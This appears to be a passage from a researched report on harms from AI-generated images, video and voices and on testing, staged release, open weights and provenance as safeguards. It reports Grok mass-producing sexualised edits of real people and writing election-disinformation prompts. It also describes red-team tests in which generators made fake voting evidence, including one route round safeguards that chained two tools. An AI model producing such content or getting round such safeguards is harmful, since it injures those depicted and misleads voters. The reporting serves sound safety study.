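Testers with legal protection would still face psychological risks. Kale and colleagues warn that exposure to CSAM can cause trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder. Authorised testing could increase that exposure, because people would still need to check at least a sample of the AI judges' decisions. The UK government promised in November 2025 to bring together experts to help protect researchers' wellbeing and prevent illegal material from leaking.

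## What harms get through?

Some generated media harms the person it shows even when nobody is fooled. If a man makes a nude picture of a colleague, labels it as AI-generated and sends it round the office, he still humiliates her. Other media does harm only when someone believes it. A fake photograph of a man stuffing ballots into a drop box cannot weaken trust in an election if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

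The difference affects which safeguards can work. An accurate label might prevent a deception if people notice it and believe it. It doesn't help the woman in the office, who needs the system to refuse the request or someone to take the picture down. Some media cause both kinds of harm. A realistic picture of a politician in handcuffs may mislead voters, and may still embarrass him after they learn the truth.

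A test shows only what a tool could produce. To show that harm occurred, someone has to find the media in circulation or hear from the people it injured. The next step is to establish what the developer's testers did, because better testing would help if they missed the failure or never looked for it, but not if they found it and the company released the product anyway.

### Grok's image editing

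On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis and pose them in sexual positions, according to a story on Newswav. Grok's account on X posted the altered photographs publicly.

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Some of the women in the altered pictures were well-known influencers, musicians or actresses, and others seemed to be ordinary users. On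 5 January, one woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" about a picture of herself.

The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, separately estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
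| Images posted by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share that counted | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The Times used two AI models on images from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to classify images as sexual or not, and reporters then checked a selection by hand. The Center, which also relied partly on AI, classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and scaled that share up to the full 4.6 million.

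Newswav reports that almost 2 million of the Center's 3 million images showed women, close to the newspaper's 1.8 million. Most of the gap between the two estimates therefore seems to come from whom each group counted.

With a random sample of 20,000, the sampling error in the Center's 65% is less than one percentage point. Sampling error matters more for the estimate of images of children. The Center found 101 of these in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000, but a count of 101 is consistent with a total between about 19,000 and 28,000.

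The definition is a bigger source of doubt. The Center counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would qualify, even though he chose to share it. As Conger and colleagues describe the methods, neither group checked whether the people shown were real or had agreed. The totals are good evidence of how much sexualised imagery Grok published, but not of how many people were victims, because one woman might appear in dozens of the pictures and some pictures might show nobody real.

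Even so, the scale was new. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual media of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The two numbers are not equivalent, because a video takes more work to make than a still image. But people had to seek out that forum, whereas Grok posted its pictures publicly on a major social network, sometimes where the woman pictured would see them.

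### What xAI changed

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation on its network to users who paid for certain features, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week, X said it would stop everyone from asking Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". In the same statement, it said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Neither X nor xAI responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

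After the new rule, Grok's account ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The rule also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions reports that the app still undressed real people after X restricted the feature on 14 January.

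By then, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigating whether the images broke their laws. Britain's offence of creating a fake intimate image without consent took effect in February, too late to cover pictures made in January.

Abuse continued on X as well. The cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed all date from February and March 2026, which shows that the January restrictions still left a way to make sexualised edits of real people. These cases make up about 3% of the conversations in that study. That figure is not directly comparable with the Center's 65%, because Fontana and colleagues counted only sexualised edits that a user had requested of a real person, while the Center also counted ordinary pictures in swimwear.

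In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting explicit fake images of prominent women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the images WIRED found. Old images can stay online after a filter starts blocking new ones, so this is stronger evidence about xAI's cleanup than about what its generator would still make.

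### Did anyone at xAI know?

A basic test would have exposed this failure. Many of the successful requests that Fontana and colleagues found were blunt, and a tester could lawfully have tried them with photographs of consenting adults. The legal ban on generating child sexual abuse material does not explain the omission, because testers could have inferred that a tool that undresses an adult on request might also undress a child.

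The public record does not show whether xAI ran such a test before 29 December. Its testers may not have looked, or they may have reported the problem and been overruled. By 31 December, the head of the company knew that Grok would put a real person in a bikini, because he had posted the picture. On 6 January, X's head of product wrote that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. X did not announce a general block until 14 January, and the block then stopped most bikini requests. So the company could have built one earlier, and during those two weeks it had plenty of evidence that the tool was failing.

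### Synthetic child sexual abuse material

An image of child sexual abuse is unacceptable even when everyone knows that a computer made it. It harms any real child it shows, and it is illegal in Britain and many other countries even if the child is invented. The best-known counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, whose totals cover different things.

| What the IWF counts | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
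|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-generated still images | – | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Realistic AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | – |
| Children's reports of faked or altered sexual images of themselves | – | 397 | 420 |

The 4,586 AI-generated images made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Analysts include an AI-generated image in this count only if it is realistic enough for UK law to treat it like a photograph. They classed another 81 less realistic but still illegal images separately. Of the 4,586 images, 180 were grids of smaller pictures, and each grid counted once. The same child can also appear in many images, so the total is not the number of children depicted.

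The sharpest change is in video. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 3,443 such videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Analysts placed 65% of them in the most severe category in UK law, compared with 23% of the AI-generated still images. The 2025 total is alarming, but the five-figure percentage increase means little because the starting number was so low.

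Still images have also increased. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports that the charity found more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the numbers as 6,310 and 4,512. The charity's annual data has a slightly higher 2025 figure, 4,586, which would make the increase 38%. The 2026 figure excludes videos, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) points out, so comparing it with the combined 2025 total of 8,029 images and videos would wrongly suggest a fall.

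Counting reports instead can reverse the trend, because a report is a web page, which may hold one image or hundreds. The notes to the UK government's announcement of its testing law compare January to October 2025 with the same months of 2024. Reports of AI-generated material more than doubled, from 199 to 426, while the number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. The Internet Watch Foundation's later release, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), gives 193 reports for all of 2024, fewer than the 199 given earlier for the first ten months. The two releases must have used slightly different definitions, so combining their numbers is unsafe.

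These figures count what analysts found, not how much material exists, so they rise when analysts search more or when offenders move to places that are easier to search. They probably also understate the AI-generated share. In 2025, analysts began to see synthetic images that were grainy and badly lit, like amateur photographs. Analysts often recognised an image as synthetic only because they already knew the victim it showed, so a synthetic image of an unknown child could easily be counted among the other 99%.

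The last row of the table is closer to a count of people harmed. Report Remove, run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the helpline Childline, lets under-18s in Britain ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) describes reports in which the child said that someone had faked or altered the image. There were 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software. Many children never tell anyone, so the true number of victims is almost certainly higher.

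Whether testing could have prevented AI-generated child sexual abuse images depends on the tool. Developers in Britain could not lawfully try to generate such images, so many commercial products were never fully tested. But offenders also train models on photographs of real abuse victims, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has found subscription sites that offer models of particular children, some clearly based on known victims. These were not red-teaming failures, because the people who built the models wanted them to make abuse images, and the original developer of an open-weight model has no way to stop them. The IWF breaks its totals down by severity, sex and age, not by generator, so they do not show how much of the material came from products that a company had tested.

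### Fake evidence of election fraud

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether six image generators would make false evidence for familiar conspiracy theories, such as mass voter fraud or rigged voting machines. It tested them in spring 2026 and again in October, before the US midterm elections.

The researchers needed a large set of prompts to show that a propagandist could work at scale. Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven authors, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that the team asked several chatbots to write 100 prompts that would work in any image tool. Most declined because the prompts would help spread disinformation. Grok wrote all 100, and did so again when the researchers repeated the exercise.

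All six generators produced deceptive media. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes fakes of a person pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The tools sometimes added convincing details nobody had requested, including government seals and real officials. Norden says each tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. He and Ahmed give examples but no success rates, so their accounts show that each tool could produce convincing fakes but not how often it did.

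The same study also tested six chatbots on written questions about election conspiracies, and the results were much better. Half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, but when the researchers posed as people who believed the false claims, all six chatbots pushed back every time, even under pressure. A company that had tested only its chatbot's written answers about elections would therefore have had little reason to worry about the images it generated.

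In October, the researchers reran the image prompts. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, report real safety improvements at only one company, OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons. Two of the other tools made convincing fakes easier to create, and the rest changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Google's Gemini made more realistic pictures and no longer added a visible watermark, but it kept an invisible one. Ahmed and Doyle's title overstates their results, since only two tools got worse.

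OpenAI's improvement may also be narrow. Within a week, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center's prompts were about the voting process, so a safeguard against fake ballots could do well in that test and still let through a fake picture of a candidate.

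The subject of the prompts also mattered in earlier tests. In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tried 40 prompts on each of four image tools, half about candidates and half about voting. It counted a failure whenever a tool made a realistic and misleading image, whether the request was plain or reworded to get past the safeguards. The tools failed in 41% of runs. All four were especially weak on voting, but only some were weak on candidates. Two and a half years later, OpenAI's tool seems to have been weaker on candidates than on voting.

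### Why the election fakes got through

The failures in the Brennan Center's tests seem to have several causes, not all of them flaws in testing. Grok may have had no rule against election disinformation to test. The chatbot replied to the researchers that "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." A chatbot can be wrong about its own rules, but Norden says the instructions xAI had published for Grok appeared to support this. A red team that checks whether a system follows its rules would report no failure here, even if the fake was convincing.

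OpenAI had a relevant safeguard, but it did not work in every version of ChatGPT. In the spring, a slower version would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, while a faster version made the memo without the label. Testers who tried only the slower version would have missed this. OpenAI had fixed the problem by October. It may be that nobody at the company had noticed the failure in the spring, or that OpenAI knew about it and had not yet fixed it.

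Meta AI produced a fake executive order after a safeguard that had once worked stopped working. A fixed benchmark should catch this kind of regression, so either Meta's tests included no such prompt or Meta saw the change and accepted it.

Researchers got one misleading image through by using two companies' tools in turn. Runway's tool drew a scene of mail tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary post, which removed the suggestion of fraud. The researchers then gave the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back. Runway's testers could reasonably have recorded a success, and Google's would have found the problem only if they had tested edits to pictures from other tools.

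Different definitions may explain the rest. In OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, only 0.35% of political prompts led to an unsafe image that got through, far below NewsGuard's 80%. But OpenAI counts an image as unsafe only if it breaks the company's rules. If those rules permit many of the pictures that NewsGuard objected to, both numbers could be right, and those pictures got through because OpenAI had decided to allow them, not because its testers had missed something.

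Outsiders are unlikely to find out which explanation is correct. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reviewed six social media platforms and found that they disclose little about how they test their AI features, EconoTimes reports. Researchers have little or no access to the systems.

### From a fake picture to a deceived voter

None of these election tests measured how many voters saw a fake or changed their minds because of one. By 26 October, NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms. These falsehoods did circulate, but the count includes claims that didn't require AI, such as a rumour typed into a post.

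A better-documented case comes from Texas. On 20 October, the day after early voting began there, a video appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as probably AI-generated and linked to Russia. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its falsehoods to users. The case shows that a fake reached the public and gained credibility, but not that it changed anyone's vote. Without knowing which generator made the video, nobody can say whether its developer's tests had missed the failure.

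Chatbots are also poor at telling people whether a picture is fake. The Brennan Center showed the generated images to several chatbots, and most judged them authentic, even images that the same chatbot had made. Some invented a story about the event or credited the picture to a real photographer. A voter who asks a chatbot to check a picture could therefore become more confident in a fake. Gemini did better in tests after 2 August, when a California law on disclosing AI-generated images took effect, because it began to check the file's metadata.

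There are reasons to doubt that such pictures change many votes. After the 2024 election, PolitiFact cited a study in which AI-generated images spread less widely than traditional memes. It also pointed out that prominent politicians can spread falsehoods without generated media. Donald Trump repeatedly claimed in speeches that immigrants were entering the country illegally in order to vote, and more than half of Americans told pollsters in October 2024 that they were concerned about non-citizens voting. Generators have improved a great deal since then, so the 2024 experience is only weakly reassuring.

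### Cloned voices

A voice-cloning service uses a recording of someone speaking to generate new speech in the same voice. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found at least six popular services that its researchers could easily use to make convincing election disinformation in the voices of leading American and European politicians, as Dawn reported. The result is more than two years old, and the services may have changed their safeguards since. It also concerns politicians, who are easier to protect than private individuals because a company can build a filter that recognises a president's voice but has no reference recording of, for example, a schoolteacher's.

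By the time of that test, someone had already used the technology to deceive voters. Before the New Hampshire primary of January 2024, voters received automated calls imitating President Biden's voice and telling them to save their vote for the general election. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) calls this the first known use of voice cloning on a significant scale to deter Americans from voting. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. A political operative later admitted to commissioning the calls, which confirms the deception but not how many people stayed home because of it.

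In that case, a filter that read a transcript might have flagged the message for urging people not to vote. Fraud against families usually lacks such a clue, because a plea for money reads the same in a transcript whether a relative or a cloned voice is speaking. To catch this fraud, a service has to confirm the speaker's consent before cloning the voice.

Neither the 2024 tests nor the Biden calls show how much money people lose to cloned voices, and police complaints are an unreliable guide. A father who sends money after a scam call can report the sum and what he heard, but he probably has no recording and can't know whether the voice was a clone, a human impressionist or a stranger crying on a bad line. Counting complaints that mention AI would include some scams that involved no cloning and miss those where the victim never suspected it. The complaints would also seldom identify the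 service that made the voice.

For the same reason, the public record rarely shows whether a voice company's testing failed. The researchers succeeded so easily with the six services in the 2024 test that a short internal test with a politician's voice would probably have exposed the weakness. Only the companies know whether they never ran such a test or ran it and released the product anyway.

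## What does delaying or limiting a release achieve?

Testing always misses some failures, so a developer also has to decide who gets a model, when, and with which features. The developer can hold back the whole model or release it to a few users first. It can leave out a risky feature, such as making videos from photographs of real people. It can also let people use the model only as a service on its own servers, instead of publishing the weights (the model's parameters).

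Delaying a release gives the developer time for more testing and gives others time to prepare. A bank, for example, might stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Releasing first to a small group shows the developer how people use the product and limits the damage a fault can do. Withholding one feature lets the developer release the rest while it builds a safeguard. Running the model as a service lets the developer enforce its rules, watch for abuse and withdraw access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this approach structured access.

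Developers often combine delays with limits on access. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) places releases on a six-level scale, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to one whose every component is public. A staged release moves along that scale, with pauses for research and monitoring. Pauses have no standard length, but Solaiman says substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

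### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news or impersonate others by email, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. The largest followed nine months later.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI used the delay. Four outside institutions studied bias, detection and possible misuse. In May, the company published samples of text from all four versions, so researchers could start training detectors before the largest model came out. OpenAI also monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but no evidence that they had done more than talk.

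That finding doesn't show whether the delay prevented harm or the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. Any misuse by governments or skilled criminals would also have been hard to observe. Meanwhile, students at two universities replicated GPT-2. A student at one decided not to publish the result, but a group at the other released a similar model, so OpenAI no longer controlled when the public would get the technology.

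### Voice Engine

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. At first, the company withheld only the riskiest feature, the ability to copy a voice from a user's recording. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model powered ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023 and a service for developers from November, but only in voices supplied by professional actors. From summer 2023, the company also demonstrated the technology to policymakers.

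OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* announced on 29 March 2024 that a few partners had begun testing its custom voice tool in late 2023, but said the company would not release it widely. One partner, a medical institute, used a recording from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech. OpenAI said any wide release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people. It also urged institutions to phase out voice authentication for bank accounts.

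More than a year later, only a short list of partners had access, BGR reported. OpenAI does not appear to have released Voice Engine generally since then, but it now sells a similar ability to developers who use GPT-Live-1, its current voice model. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) tells customers to ask OpenAI's sales team whether they are eligible. The table compares the 2024 preview with the terms in OpenAI's developer guide.

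| | Voice Engine preview, 2024 | Custom voices from recordings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A small group of partners | Eligible customers, through the sales team |
| Sample of the speaker | 15 seconds | 10 to 60 seconds for GPT-Live |
| Consent | Partners had to obtain it | The speaker records a set sentence, and the voice must match the sample |
| Other limits | No tools that let individual users create their own voices | 20 voices per organisation |

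The recorded sentence is a version of the first safeguard that OpenAI proposed in 2024. The guide doesn't mention a no-go list. OpenAI has been less strict about voices made from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice". Any developer using its service can create one, though the rules forbid asking for an imitation of a named person. A description also conveys much less about an individual's voice than a recording does. In ChatGPT, GPT-Live speaks only in preset voices, according to CMOtech.

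OpenAI launched GPT-Live on 8 July (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026), before all its detection tools were ready. It added an invisible watermark and a public tool for checking audio files on 31 July, before GPT-Live-1 became available to outside developers in September.

Holding back Voice Engine probably did not prevent much fraud. Several startups already sold voice cloning when OpenAI announced its preview (Fortune, 2024), and the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that year that six popular services would readily imitate politicians. A commentator for GZERO Media argued that OpenAI did not need a limited trial to understand the risks, because criminals were already imitating people's children to demand money. The risks were clear, but a company may still need time to build defences against risks it understands. The consent check is an improvement on a partner's promise. OpenAI's advice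 to banks could also have reduced fraud committed with other companies' tools, if the banks followed it.

### Sora

OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and released it that December. The *Sora System Card* (2024) describes the ten months between in unusual detail. Early in the year, red teamers tested a version without the product's safeguards. From September, testers in nine countries examined more than 15,000 generations as OpenAI added and adjusted its filters. They found that some kinds of scene weakened the protections against sexual content, and that people could turn harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deceptive videos. OpenAI strengthened its filters in response.

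More than 300 artists and other early users also made over 500,000 requests. They told OpenAI that the visible watermark limited their work, so the company let paying customers download videos without it, though the files kept their C2PA metadata. A trial among artists was likely to produce this feedback, because a watermark hinders their work and mainly protects other people.

At launch, only some users could upload images or videos of people. OpenAI monitored that group closely and barred uploads showing minors.

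Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025, along with a social media app. OpenAI admitted people by invitation and barred them from uploading videos or photorealistic images of people. It blocked depictions of public figures unless they had opted in, and every video carried a visible watermark, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025).

The invitation system was less restrictive than it sounds. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* reports that the app had 100,000 downloads on its first day and later passed a million. Some of the people who downloaded it may have been waiting for an invitation. Developers gained access to Sora 2 on 6 October, according to TechInformed. The six days between the app's launch and developer access were enough to notice an obvious failure but left little time to study misuse and build a new safeguard.

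OpenAI later lifted some of the limits. By 23 March 2026, users could make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that the people shown had consented. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says that these videos had stricter filters and always carried a watermark when shared. At launch, OpenAI had promised visible watermarks on all Sora videos, but the 2026 document promises them only on "many". Users still could not depict public figures who had not opted in.

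The company said it had continued to strengthen its guardrails, but gave no figures for attempted or successful misuse. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether evidence from the first six months justified lifting the ban on photographs. An attestation is also much weaker than the recorded consent that OpenAI requires for a custom voice, because a user can lie.

One day later, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app had caused alarm about deepfakes (AP, 2026), but Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported commercial reasons for the closure. OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus, and Sora used a lot of scarce computing power. Downloads had fallen 45% by January. The app and website closed on 26 April, and developers were to lose access on 24 September, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*.

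The closure is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI would withdraw a dangerous product, but it shows that the owner of a hosted model can stop people from using it. The closure could not remove copies of Sora videos that people had already posted elsewhere.

### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, restricted its video generator Seedance 2.0 after a public failure. In February 2026, Pan Tianhong, the founder of a Chinese technology media outlet, uploaded a photograph of his face and received a video with a voice almost identical to his, although he had not supplied a voice sample. ByteDance urgently suspended the feature that produced the voice, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Testers who checked only the visuals generated from uploaded photographs would have missed this problem.

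Sixth Tone reports that Pan's post drew millions of views and that a staff member said the company would restrict the use of real people as reference material. The model launched in China that month. ByteDance then paused the worldwide launch after Disney and other studios accused it of copyright infringement, according to TechNode's sources in *ByteDance pauses global launch of Seedance 2.0 after Hollywood copyright disputes* (2026).

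On 26 March, ByteDance's video editor CapCut extended Seedance 2.0 to more markets in Africa, South America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Only some paying users had access at first, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ByteDance quietly rolls out Seedance 2.0 globally* (2026). CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* says that an outside red-teaming company helped test the model, and that users could not make videos from pictures or clips containing real faces during the initial rollout. The Next Web (2026) called the new safeguards "substantive, at least on paper". The model later reached the United States with the same promised restrictions, according to No Film School's *Seedance 2.0*.

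ByteDance used the pause to test and restrict its product, although lawyers seem to have had at least as much to do with the delay as safety staff. The restrictions may depend on where a customer buys access. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* attributes the block on real faces to CapCut and notes that ByteDance's services for developers and outside companies also sold the model. If any of those sellers allowed real faces, a customer whom CapCut refused could buy access there instead.

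### When is a delay worth it?

Suppose a new voice service would produce 1,000 fraudulent recordings a week, and 80% of the fraudsters would switch to a rival if it were unavailable. Holding the service back for eight weeks would prevent

8 × 1,000 × (1 − 0.8) = 1,600

fraudulent recordings. With no rival to switch to, it would prevent all 8,000.

If the developer does nothing else with the eight weeks, fraud starts at the full rate on release day. If the developer uses the time to build a consent check that stops half of the attempts, and 80% of the people stopped switch to a rival, the check prevents another 5,200 recordings in the first year (52 × 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2). These numbers are invented, but they show how an improvement made during a delay can matter more than the delay itself. A developer could also add the check after release, but people could use the service without it until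 then.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. That estimate is about when AI will gain new abilities, and other research towards them continues during the delay. A finished media generator already has its abilities, so withholding it for six weeks prevents the public from misusing it for the full six weeks, though it is uncertain how many people would use another tool instead.

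*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) argues that a gradual release gives developers more time to find vulnerabilities and limits the harm from those they find. This works well for faults that ordinary use exposes, such as a filter that blocks harmless requests, but less well for deliberate abuse, because a small trial may contain no abusers.

A small trial that turns up little misuse is weak evidence that a feature is safe to open to everyone. If one person in 10,000 would work hard to misuse a video generator, a random group of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including such a person, while a million users would include about 100. The chance in a trial like Sora's is probably even lower, because the company chooses the participants and knows who they are. Red teamers can make up for some of this, but they have less time than the public and may not share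 its motives. A developer learns more by widening access in several steps and checking for abuse at each one.

Delay also has drawbacks. Patients who could have recovered a version of their voice had to wait or use another supplier. Solaiman warns that closed releases concentrate power in a few large companies and make it harder for outsiders to study their models. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a feature whose misuse has an obvious victim, such as unrestricted voice cloning, than for a whole generator that people mostly use harmlessly. They are hardest to justify if the developer cannot say what needs to happen before release.

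### Why open weights can't be recalled

The provider of a hosted service can limit how many requests a person makes, trace abuse to an account and replace a faulty version for everyone. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do none of this. A later version may be safer, but people can keep using the one they have.

A developer can still run the model as a service first, fix the problems it finds, and then publish the weights of the improved version. Stability AI tried a form of this with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release began, as Solaiman reports.

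Stable Diffusion's later history shows how long an early release can matter. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared three generations of the model on Civitai, a website where people share generators and their output. The first generation, 1.x, was trained on lightly filtered web images. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for 2.x, released in November 2022, then appears to have relaxed the filtering for SDXL in 2023.

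| Generation | Search results for sexual images | Adapted models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per non-sexual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The raw counts exaggerate what filtering did to the model. The ratios imply that Civitai had roughly 76,000 non-sexual models based on 1.x but only about 900 based on 2.x, so people used 2.x far less for every purpose. Sexual models were about 33% of the total for 1.x and 17% for 2.x, a much smaller fall than in the raw counts. Some users complained that 2.0 was also bad at celebrities and artists' styles, and one wrote that people had abandoned it because it could not make sexual images. They could abandon it because they still had 1.x on their computers. If Stability AI had offered the models only as a service, it could have switched the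 old version off.

The same pattern is emerging in video. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular families of open-weight video models in October 2025. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 94% of the sexual videos they counted on Civitai and 91% of the other videos, so its share of the sexual videos mostly reflects its popularity. The difference was larger among adapted models on Civitai and an archive of the site, where Wan accounted for 62% of the sexual models and 41% of the rest. These counts include lawful sexual content and pictures of invented people, so they indicate which tools an abuser would find useful but do not measure abuse.

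None of the ten developers' technical reports mentioned a staged release. None described testing whether users could retrain the model to produce sexual content, although adapted models are a major source of misuse. The developers may have done more than they reported. When researchers asked all ten for details, only one replied, and its reply was brief.

Offenders' behaviour provides more direct evidence. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that open models remain the "tool of choice" for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, because they run privately and without moderation. Analysts found 202 adapted models on one dark web forum. Some forums ban members who use cloud services such as Grok for this purpose, because the activity could be traced. This suggests that account records deter some offenders even when a service's filters are weak.

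Developers released several open video models in 2025, and offenders adopted them immediately, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The charity recorded a steep rise in abuse videos that year and says the new models may have contributed, though its count also depends on where its analysts look.

Websites that distribute models can make them harder to find, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to another site, Hugging Face. Kamachee and colleagues report that some remained there for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

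A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still restrict it after release, which nobody could do to thousands of private copies. X was able to restrict Grok after it produced sexualised images, though those images also show that this control doesn't guarantee safety.

Open weights also have benefits that a service cannot fully match. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, and people can use it without depending on a large company. Kamachee and colleagues therefore do not propose banning open models. They want developers to remove sexual content from the training data, add protections that resist retraining, and test the model in stages before publishing it.

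Critics could answer that this is pointless now that capable models are already available without such protections. Creţu and colleagues found that filtering training data offers no protection against people who can retrain an open model, which supports that view. Kamachee and colleagues reply that many perpetrators are teenagers with little skill, who may give up if the easiest tools don't work. They compare this with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find the pirated material.

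The comparison is reasonable for a schoolboy who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate with a free app, but much less so for members of the dark web forums, who train and share models themselves. A safer model released next year would matter to them mainly if it were the only way to get better pictures or video than their current models can produce.

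## How do provenance tools work, and how reliable are they?

Provenance tools can sometimes help people find out where a picture or recording came from, even when every filter has failed. A newspaper editor might need them when someone posts a fake photograph of ballot-stuffing, because restricting a generator doesn't affect the images it has already made.

Developers use three kinds of provenance tool: signed C2PA metadata, invisible watermarks, and private, searchable databases of their systems' past outputs. A screenshot removes the metadata but usually leaves the watermark, and a database search may match a picture that has lost both.

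All of these tools give evidence about where a file came from, but even valid provenance data does not prove that the content is true, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report. A genuine photograph of a flood would pass every check even if its caption named the wrong country.

### C2PA metadata

C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that publishes the standard. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part.

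Suppose ChatGPT makes a picture. The software records facts about it, such as which tool made it, when, and whether AI was involved. It also calculates a hash of the image, a short code that would be completely different if one pixel changed. It then signs the facts and the hash with a secret key, and attaches a certificate that links the key to OpenAI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this package of signed statements a manifest.

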